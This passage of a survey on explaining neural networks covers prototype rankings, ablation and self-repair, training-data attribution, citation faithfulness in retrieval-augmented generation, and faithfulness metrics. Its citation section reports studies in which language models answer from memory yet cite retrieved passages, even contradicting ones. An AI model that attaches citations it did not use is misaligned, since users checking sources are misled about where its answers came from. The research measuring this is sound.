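Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. In their hypothetical example, a layer processing "202" at the end of "1,808,202" might add signals for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might remove the first two. An autoencoder between the layers would show all three features as active, and a user couldn't tell which would remain. The cancellation is well supported, but Patrawala and colleagues haven't tested this explanation for it.

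How often a feature is active is also a poor guide to its effect. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares the two across 20 autoencoders of four types. In three types, features that were active less often were more likely to affect the output. The opposite was true of the fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations for each input.

"Inert" can also describe a feature that stays inactive but could affect the output if activated. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a small artificial model whose true features were known, then looked for autoencoder features whose vectors matched them. Of 22 matched features, 17 in a poor autoencoder and 2 in a good one never became active when the true feature was present. Some of them could still steer the model when Bal activated them artificially. A display of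 active features would therefore omit them even when the signals they match were present.

### Ranking features by influence

Researchers often estimate an internal feature's influence with the same product that HiResCAM uses for heatmaps:

estimated effect = activation × gradient of the margin

The product of a feature's activation and its gradient gives the feature's exact effect in a last layer that only multiplies and adds. In earlier layers it is approximate, because the gradient describes the effect of a slight change and removing a feature is a large change. Suppose a later layer passes on only the part of a signal above 3. If the activation is 5, the layer passes on 2. The gradient there is 1, so the estimated effect is 5 × 1 = 5, but removing the feature would lower the output by only 2.

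Attribution graphs extend this idea from single features to chains of them. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic train a network related to an autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features take the internal vector at one layer as input and approximate what that layer and later ones compute from it. For a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms so that the approximation matches the model's actual values, and they hold the attention weights and normalization factors fixed. The effect of one feature on the next is then its activation times a fixed number, so they can trace the strongest effects back from the output to the words of the prompt.

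Because the features can write to several layers, such a graph can in principle show both a signal and its later cancellation. But the attention weights are held fixed, so the graph can't show why a head drew on one word rather than another. The error terms are part of the calculation but have no interpretation, and removing weak connections to make the graph readable may discard many small effects that add up.

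Keeping only features that affect the final output can also leave out what caused those features to activate. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) examines a graph of how a small language model continues a numbered list with "4". The graph contains a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no features leading to it. When Mueller repeated the analysis with this feature's activation as the outcome to explain, the new graph showed features for particular numbers leading to features for lists of numbers, then to features for increasing sequences. The first graph omitted these earlier features because their individual effects on the final output were too small.

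A feature can activate another feature that affects the output, yet have no overall effect on the output itself. In an example Mueller borrows from philosophy, a hiker sees a falling boulder and ducks. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The same thing happens in a network if feature A activates feature B to the same strength as itself and the output is B minus A. Removing B lowers the output, but removing A also removes B, so the output stays the same. A path through a graph is therefore not evidence that the feature at its start made a difference to the output.

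Ranking features by the damage from ablating them avoids the gradient approximation, but the ranking can still mislead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a few enormous values can put up to 99.9 percent of the variation in a model's internal vectors along one direction. Each autoencoder divides that direction among a different set of features, which then dominate the importance ranking. On average, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in a retrained autoencoder, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 had a match in the affected models.

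### When other components compensate

A more general difficulty with ablation is that the rest of the model may respond to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to the answer's logit when nothing else changes. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output for another prompt and let later layers respond.

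The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers also lose information they need. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely answer also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

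Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the removal.

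Part of the repair happens even if no other head or neuron responds. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final vector by a number that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, which lowers the divisor and increases the contribution of everything that remains. Suppose the head supplies 0.5 of a logit of 15, and the smaller divisor raises the remaining 14.5 by 2 percent. The logit is then 14.79, so it has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30 percent of the repair.

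Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the rest comes from components that were already opposing the removed one. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to a margin, and a later neuron subtracts half of whatever the first one adds. Removing the first neuron lowers the margin by only 2, because the subtraction disappears too. No new component has switched on, but it looks as if something has compensated for half of the loss.

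To test this, the researchers gradually changed the signal of the one or two neurons that mattered most when each of four models judged a statement true or false. If a later component were a backup that switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of 81 later directions changed roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 of them in opposition to it. Lines fitted at three signal levels also predicted the contributions at the levels in between fairly well. The researchers chose the 81 directions for their association with words for truth and falsity, so the sample isn't random. But they also tested ten heads on the older task where backup heads were first described, and seven behaved the same way.

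If Ahmad and colleagues are right, ablation often understates a component's role by less than it seems to. In the example, the first neuron's net effect on the margin was 2, so the direct effect of 4 overstates it. When another component is a true backup, the removed component contributed the full 4 in the original computation, and ablation understates its contribution. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from the size of the repair alone, so they also have to measure what the other components were doing before the ablation.

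### Causes that single ablations miss

Backup components are hard to find because removing one changes little while the primary component still works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight known backup heads among the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely separated the backups from the rest, with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much each head's importance grew after the three primary heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

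Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption, because the backup would act if the primary component failed. The backup usually compensates only partly, so removing the primary component still has some effect, and researchers can then look for the backup. They have a harder time knowing where to start when two active components are each enough to produce the output, as with the two forked-tail prototypes, because removing either one alone has no effect. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of this kind in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects, so removing one still makes a measurable difference.

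Testing every combination of features would solve the problem in principle, but an autoencoder with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs alone. Mueller recommends using more varied test data and, besides removing active features, activating inactive ones to see whether the behaviour appears. Activating features would identify both tail prototypes, since either can produce the output on its own. A feature can explain a particular output only if it was also active on the input that produced it, because activating it artificially can reveal effects that played no part in that output.

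## Similar training examples and cited passages shown as reasons

Internal features are hard to read, so some systems explain an output with material people already understand, such as a photograph from the training set or a passage from a document. Wolf and colleagues cite several studies in which people found explanations by example the easiest to follow. A typical explanation of this kind is that an image is a cat because similar training images were cats.

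A nearest-neighbour classifier bases its output on similar training examples, predicting the most common label among the closest ones. Most networks don't use their training examples directly when they classify. The examples affected the output earlier, by shaping the weights, and the closest one may not have had the most influence.

### Training examples with weights

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to rewrite a network's class scores as a sum over its training examples. Their result requires a training objective that penalizes large class weights in the last layer. Once training has settled,

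score of class c = the sum, over all training examples, of (weight of the example for c) × (similarity of the example to the input)

The similarity is the dot product of the two vectors that enter the last layer. Training converges when the examples' effect on the class weights exactly balances the penalty, which pushes the weights towards zero. The class weights are then a weighted sum of the training vectors, and multiplying that sum by the input's vector gives the formula. Yeh and colleagues call the examples with the largest positive or negative terms representer points.

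Suppose a class score depends on two training examples.

| Training example | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

Displaying the nearest example would show the first one, although the second contributes more than four times as much. As with learned prototypes, similarity is only one of the two factors multiplied to get an example's contribution.

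Each training example's weight depends on how well the network fits it. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's weight for its own class is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. An example the network classifies with a probability of 0.99 therefore has a tenth of the weight of one it classifies with a probability of 0.90. A clear, typical photograph may closely resemble many inputs and still contribute little to the network's output for any of them.

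Weights can also be negative. In one case from Yeh and colleagues, a network mistook an antelope for a deer. The training examples that most lowered the antelope score were photographs that contained antelopes but were labeled as another animal in the picture. These examples help explain the mistake, and a list of similar deer photographs would have left them out.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) proved in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* that any explanation by training examples that meets a set of natural requirements must combine each example's overall importance to the model with its similarity to the input.

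### Leaving an example out of training

Influence functions measure something else. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, give the definition that Koh and Liang proposed in 2017:

influence of an example = loss on the new input after training without the example − loss after training with it

A large positive value means that the model would have done worse on this input without the example. Retraining once per example would take far too long, so researchers estimate the difference:

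influence ≈ (gradient of the input's loss) · H⁻¹ (gradient of the example's loss)

The gradients measure how each loss changes with the model's parameters. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move if the example were removed from the training data.

A representer value measures how much a training example contributes to the current score, while an influence function estimates how the score would change if the network were retrained without that example. Suppose the training set contains two identical copies of an example, each contributing 0.20 to a score. If the network were retrained without one copy, it would fit the other less well, so the remaining copy's weight would grow and the score would fall by less than 0.20. The encoder might change too, which the representer formula does not account for. Someone deciding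 whether to delete an example therefore needs an influence function.

### Tests of similarity-based explanations

Hanawa and colleagues tested 14 ways of choosing the most relevant training example, on images, texts and tables. First, the ranking had to pass Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test. Second, the top example had to belong to the class the model predicted. Third, when they merged the original classes into two at random, so that cats and frogs might share a label, the top example for a cat still had to be a cat. The table gives average success rates for five of the methods.

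| Ranking by | Random model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine of last-layer vectors | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product of last-layer vectors | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Dot products and influence functions did badly because they favour long vectors. If the input's vector has length 1, a training example of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 has a dot product of 0.9, while one of length 20 with a cosine of only 0.1 has a dot product of 2.0. In the experiments, a few training examples with very long vectors ranked first for many inputs, whatever the input's class.

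Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, which ignores the gradients' length. This is sound advice for choosing examples that users will accept, but the researchers acknowledge that the second and third tests measure plausibility. An example that seems implausible may still have influenced the model. For instance, a photograph of a dog may have changed how a network scores cats. The recommended method also has an advantage in the same-class test, because its gradients depend on the labels. Ignoring length discards how strongly each example affected the model, which is part of what an influence function is meant to estimate.

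### Tracing a language model's output to its training data

Language models are trained on so much text that many documents may state the same fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of finding the source of a factual answer from an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25, a standard search method, matches words. Their own method, TrackStar, compares gradients, much as influence functions do. To measure influence, they trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

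BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding ones that changed the model's answer. Many influential passages only reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common or what kind of answer a question usually has. The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models and after more training. One extra training step at the end can't show how a passage affected the model when it was first trained on it, but the result is good evidence that stating a fact and influencing an answer are different properties.

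In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that they knew which documents each fact came from. They then checked what share of a fact's documents each method ranked at the top. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a gradient-based method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions. Ranking documents by the similarity of the model's final internal vectors did poorly throughout. BM25, which matches words, did well, but the invented function names made matching unusually easy.

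Yu and colleagues found two reasons for the failures. First, the standard methods average a document's score over all its tokens, although only a few state the fact. Second, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, which also shrinks representer weights, so a token the model now predicts confidently gets almost no credit. Removing this factor and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

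They also tested the first change on a benchmark of real facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. The change increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8 to 40 percent for TRAK, and the two changes together increased it from 30 to 46 percent for EK-FAC. This is the strongest of these tests because it measures the effect of removing documents, which influence methods are meant to predict, and because it removes many at once, so a remaining document is less likely to make up for a deleted one.

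In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model towards and away from a text it has generated, then look for the training examples whose loss changes most.

Systems that serve users often show similar training text because finding it takes much less computation than estimating which text influenced the output. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for word-for-word matches with a model's answer in about 4.5 seconds. They warn that users shouldn't interpret the matches as causes of the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a model whose concept-based explanations come from its own computation. For training data, however, it retrieves the passages with the most similar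 representations and doesn't estimate the effect of removing them.

### Citations that a model attaches to an answer it already has

A model may not have used the passage it cites, although the link seems more direct than with a similar training example because the passage was in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers with numbered citations. But a model may have already learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It can then give that answer without using the passage and cite it anyway, and the text will look the same as if it had used the passage.

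Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as correct if the passage supports the statement, and as faithful only if the passage was also among those retrieved and causally affected the statement.

Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to give cited answers, on real questions from web users. After the model answered, they took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked again. Between 63 and 70 percent of the new answers repeated the phrase. In those answers, the model cited the altered passage for the phrase 12 percent of the time when the passage was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had previously cited it for something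 else.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57 percent of citations are post-rationalized. Their experiment more directly shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage. The model might still have taken the answer from one of the other passages, so the 57 percent figure doesn't measure how often it answered from memory.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked each question twice, once with a relevant passage and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal activations between the two runs. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or prevent the citation, apparently because it recorded whether the same name had appeared in the passage. The activation at the answer itself mattered less than they had expected.

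When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved in citing, over 90 percent of missing citations appeared, and the answers hardly changed. The decision to cite is therefore at least partly separate from the answer. But they didn't trace how the model produced its answers, and they studied only one model in detail.

### Changing the passage and asking again

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested more directly whether an answer came from the retrieved passages. The researchers found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the new number, and had answered from memory if it repeated the old one. In one case, the altered passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model still answered 1977 and cited three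 of those passages.

Across six models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the answers that the test could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of those answers included a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. The rate also depended on how far the researchers moved the date.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
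| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may be right to reject an absurd date, so the smallest change gives the fairest estimate. An early version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the true date in a title. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

These rates apply when memory and passage disagree. In ordinary use the two usually agree, and either may be enough to produce the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those 220. Deleting a passage is therefore a weak test, just as removing one of the two forked-tail prototypes was. Methods that delete one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 at separating the two kinds of answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

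Software that checks whether the passages support the claim did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is inevitable, since a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, but in their experiment the altered passages contradicted the remembered date, and the software missed the contradiction. A better checker could have caught those cases, but even a perfect one couldn't tell where an answer came from when the passage and the model's memory agree.

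### What such a citation is still good for

A passage can be good evidence for a claim without having caused the model to make it. A reader who opens the source can check the claim either way. For example, Liu and colleagues suggest using their tool to check a model's statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The user can open a matching document, often find the original web page, and judge whether to trust it.

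Adding citations after the answer is written can even make checking easier. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) reports that this approach covered more of the relevant sources than citing while writing, with similar accuracy. Human evaluators also found a slightly lower rate of hallucinated citations, 37 percent compared with 41 percent. At either rate, a reader can't assume that a cited source supports the claim.

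A model that looks for support after it has produced an answer may pass over sources that contradict it. A citation is also a poor guide to fixing a wrong answer, because correcting the cited document may not change an answer that came from the model's memory.

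## What faithfulness metrics measure and what they miss

Abbas and colleagues tested whether a model had used a passage by changing the passage and asking again. Most faithfulness metrics work the same way. Researchers change the evidence an explanation shows, or everything except that evidence, and record how the output changes. They average the results over many inputs to get one number for an explanation method. That number depends on what they remove, what they put in its place and which output they record.

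### Removing or keeping the evidence

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers, defines two popular metrics. If p is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, then

comprehensiveness = p with the full input − p without the evidence shown

sufficiency = p with the full input − p with only the evidence shown

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score, because the model's output depends on the evidence, and a low sufficiency score, because the evidence is nearly enough by itself to produce that output. Some researchers use the logit instead of the probability. The table scores the three-prototype network both ways, for displays that show a single prototype. Removing a prototype means setting its similarity to zero.

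| Prototype shown | Ranked first by | Comprehensiveness, logit of A | Comprehensiveness, probability of A | Sufficiency, logit of A | Sufficiency, probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Similarity | 0.18 | −0.021 | 1.50 | 0.150 |
| 2 | Contribution | 0.90 | 0.014 | 0.78 | 0.112 |
| 3 | Margin | 0.60 | 0.135 | 1.08 | −0.007 |

Prototype 1, the closest match, does worst in every column. Prototype 2 does best on both metrics with the logit, and prototype 3 does best on both with the probability. The logit shows what contributed to A's score, while the probability shows what made A more likely than B. Choosing between them therefore means choosing which question the explanation should answer.

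The logit version of comprehensiveness shares a weakness with ranking by contribution. Adding the same number to a prototype's weights for both classes raises the prototype's comprehensiveness, although every probability stays the same.

Probability has a different weakness when there are more than two classes, because it compares a class with all its rivals at once. With class C from the earlier example included, removing prototype 2 lowers A's probability by 0.118, and removing prototype 3 lowers it by 0.087. Prototype 2 now ranks first, so a researcher who wants to know why A beat B in particular has to measure the margin between A and B.

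*ERASER* compares each ranking of words with a random one because it is hard to say how large a good score should be. One ranking comes from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. The table gives averages over explanations containing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words. In FEVER, the model checks a claim against a source text.

| Ranking | Agreement with people, film reviews | Comprehensiveness, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Comprehensiveness, FEVER | Sufficiency, FEVER |
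|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On FEVER, attention did no better than chance. On film reviews, attention agreed best with the words people had marked, but the words LIME picked had more effect on the output. This measure of effect may favor LIME, since both work by removing words.

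### Removing features one after another

A single cut-off, such as the top 10 percent, can make one method look better by luck. Deletion curves avoid this by removing features in order of rank and recording the score after each step. The average fall across all steps is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Insertion curves start from a blank or blurred input and restore the highest-ranked features first, so the score recovers quickly if the ranking is good.

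In the three-prototype network, removing prototypes in order of contribution lowers A's logit the most, by an average of 1.02, compared with 0.95 for the margin order and 0.74 for the similarity order. The margin order lowers A's probability the most, by an average of 0.103, compared with 0.073 for the contribution order and 0.025 for the similarity order. Anyone using a curve to compare the orders therefore still has to choose between the logit and the probability.

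These metrics use only the order of the features. Infidelity also tests the numbers attached to them:

infidelity = the average, over many changes to the input, of (predicted change in score − actual change)²

Suppose an explanation lists the contributions 0.18, 0.90 and 0.60, and a researcher removes the prototypes one at a time. The explanation's infidelity is zero, which is perfect, if the score is A's logit, but 0.26, which is poor, if the score is the margin. An explanation that lists the effects on the margin gets 0.26 for the logit and zero for the margin.

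### Retraining after removal

A model may respond strangely to an image full of blanked-out pixels because its training data had no such images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers rank the pixels of every image with the method they want to test, replace the top-ranked ones with a constant and train a new network on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the pixels held information that the rest of the image didn't. The researchers repeated the training five times for each method and amount of removal.

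Retraining solves one problem but changes what is measured. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, AOPC evaluates one model, while ROAR evaluates a series of new ones, so its results reflect more about which features matter in the dataset. Suppose the seabird classifier relies on forked tails. A network retrained on pictures without tails might learn to recognize terns by their beaks and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the tail a low score, although the original classifier depended on it. The ROAR paper acknowledges a related limit, which is that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

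The test also seems to favour smooth heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. For three methods, including Integrated Gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70 percent of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA, but blurring InputIBA's heatmaps closed the gap. Blurring adds no information about the network. It probably helps because a retrained network can guess an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related test, ROAD.

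The computation ROAR requires also limits its use. Testing eight methods at five levels with three repetitions takes 120 training runs, and *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) left out the large ImageNet dataset for that reason.

### How a ranking by similarity can pass

To test Proto-lm, Xie and colleagues adapted the comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics to whole prototypes. For each text, they removed the 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of prototypes most similar to it by setting their class weights to zero, and recorded the relative fall in the predicted class's logit. They also kept only those prototypes, and did the same with the least similar ones.

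On average over four tasks, removing more of the most similar prototypes lowered the logit further, and keeping more of them preserved more of it. Removing the least similar prototypes had little effect. The researchers took these trends as evidence that the prototypes are faithful to the model's decisions. But the displays they were defending rank prototypes by similarity and ignore the weights.

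The training method explains much of this. Like ProtoPNet, Proto-lm starts with weights that favour each prototype's own class, and it learns to place texts close to prototypes of their own class. On a task with two classes, the most similar half of the prototypes will mostly belong to the predicted class and supply most of its points, so removing them is bound to lower the logit. As long as the removed prototypes contribute positively, removing more of them lowers the logit further, whatever the order.

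A small example shows how a poor ranking can pass. Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 2.35 from four prototypes.

| Prototype | Similarity | Class weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The next table gives the share of the logit that disappears under three removal orders.

| Number removed | Most similar first | Least similar first | Largest contribution first |
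|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 4% | 68% |
| 2 | 87% | 13% | 87% |

Xie and colleagues compared only the first two orders, and ranking by similarity does well against ranking by dissimilarity. The mistake shows up only in comparison with the third order, since the closest prototype supplies less than a third as many points as the next one. It no longer shows up once the test removes two prototypes, because the similarity ranking and the third order then pick the same pair. Proto-lm's smallest test removes ten of a network's 1,000 prototypes, twice as many as the five in the display.

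The missing comparison is therefore to remove the same small number of prototypes, ranked by their contribution to the predicted class. Koulogeorge and colleagues propose that ranking but didn't measure how much more the logit falls when its top prototypes are removed.

### Removing the largest contributor

Proto-Trex, an older text network, shows how much the two rankings can differ. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) describes the network, which has ten prototypes and displays them ranked by similarity multiplied by class weight. The table lists the top four prototypes for a restaurant review that praises "the good food and kind service".

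| Prototype | Similarity | Class weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| P8 | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 |
| P4 | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 |
| P6 | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| P2 | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

P8 is the least similar of the four but contributes the most. Its text describes a "great hidden gem in the middle of Mandalay" and mentions neither food nor service. P6 describes great food and phenomenal service, so most people would find it a more convincing match, but it contributes only about a quarter as much. This is one example, and it omits the weights for the negative class, which are needed to calculate the margin. But it shows that a trained network's weights can be unequal enough to make the order by contribution the reverse of the order by similarity.

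Friedrich and colleagues then removed the top prototype for each film review in a test set and measured accuracy again. With the language model SBERT, accuracy fell from 80.05 to 69.66 percent, and with GPT-2 it fell from 84.57 to 49.91 percent, about the same as guessing. So the top prototype was necessary for many decisions. More decisions changed than the fall in accuracy shows, because some changes would have turned wrong answers into right ones.

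The experiment has no control, though. Removing the most similar prototype, or a random one, would have shown how much of the fall was due to the ranking. The GPT-2 version also compares short groups of words and doesn't move its prototypes onto real texts, so removing a prototype tests the learned vector, which the displayed text only approximates.

Friedrich and colleagues also report comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but for passages that people had marked as the reasons for each review's label. With SBERT, the scores were 0.22 and −0.08, which shows that the network's confidence depended on passages people consider relevant. These scores don't test the prototype explanations, which played no part in choosing the passages. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that passages marked by people don't necessarily score well on either metric, so they are a poor standard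 for faithfulness.

### Birds with removable parts

Computer-generated images allow researchers to remove a whole beak instead of covering it with grey pixels. *FunnyBirds* (2023) presents artificial birds with five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a tail is an ordinary input for the classifier. The benchmark includes these tests, each scored from 0 to 1:

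- Preservation: how often the prediction stays the same with only the highlighted parts left.
- Deletion: how often it changes without those parts.
- Distractibility: how well the explanation avoids parts and background objects that hardly affect the class score.
- Single deletion: how well the importance of each part matches the fall in the logit when that part alone is missing. A score of 0.5 means no correlation.
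- Target sensitivity: whether explanations of two different classes highlight the parts that belong to each.

| Method | Preservation | Deletion | Distractibility | Single deletion | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
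| BagNet | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

ProtoPNet does well when researchers keep or remove everything it highlights, partly because it highlights too much. The distractibility metric detects this problem. An explanation that marked the whole bird would pass both tests without showing the user which parts of the bird decided the output.

The single-deletion score of 0.24 corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.52, since 0.5 stands for no correlation. Parts with a higher displayed importance therefore tended to matter less. The benchmark calculates importance as similarity times class weight, so ignoring the weights can't explain the low score. The boxes are a more likely cause. Of the image patches ProtoPNet matched, 26.3 percent touched no part of a bird and 18.5 percent contained four or five parts. The patch touched the same part as the matching prototype in 510 of 1,000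 cases.

To give each part one "ground truth" importance value, the benchmark also relies on the assumption that the model processes parts separately, which the researchers admit needn't be true. The artificial birds are much simpler than photographs. Even so, the target-sensitivity test is stronger evidence than most, because it checks that an explanation changes when the class being explained changes.

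### The replacement value and redundant features

For ordinary images and text, nobody knows what the input would have looked like without a feature, so researchers have to invent a replacement, and their choice can reverse a ranking. If they replace each similarity in the three-prototype network with an average of 0.5 instead of zero, comprehensiveness measured on A's probability becomes −0.009 for prototype 1, 0.002 for prototype 2 and exactly zero for prototype 3. Prototype 2 now ranks first, and prototype 3, which decided the class, appears to have no effect.

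Neither value is simply correct. Using zero shows what would happen if the match were absent, and using the average shows what was unusual about this input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, find the same choice in American credit law. A lender that denies a loan must state the "principal reasons". The official guidance offers two sample methods for finding them. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other compares the applicant with all applicants. The two methods could give the same applicant different reasons.

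Redundant features cause a different problem. In the network with two forked-tail prototypes, removing one tail lowers the probability of A from 0.769 to 0.599 but doesn't change the predicted class. That tail therefore scores 0.170 on comprehensiveness and zero on a test that counts changed predictions. It gets full score on a preservation test, because either tail alone is enough to keep the class unchanged.

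The metrics differ here in much the same way as the philosophical accounts. Comprehensiveness, which is measured by removing a feature, resembles the simple counterfactual test, and sufficiency, which is measured by keeping only that feature, resembles Mackie's. But sufficiency is measured with the other features set to just one value, usually zero, whereas Mackie's test and an abductive explanation cover every value those features could take. In deeper networks, components that compensate for a removal can also lower a comprehensiveness score.

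Some explanations also score worse because of how much information the metric removes when testing them. Newer metrics for language models weaken each word in proportion to its importance score instead of deleting a fixed number of words. The amount of information removed therefore differs between a method that gives many words middling scores and one that gives a few words high scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected loss, so that a method's result depends on which words it scores as important rather than on how much information is removed.

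### When metrics rank explanations differently

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation of the same output highest. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each explanation shows its top two features.

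| Features shown | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation gives all four single-feature effects exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But features 3 and 4 can largely substitute for each other, so removing either one lowers the score only a little, while removing both lowers it by 19. There is no measurement error here, and more data wouldn't settle which explanation is best.

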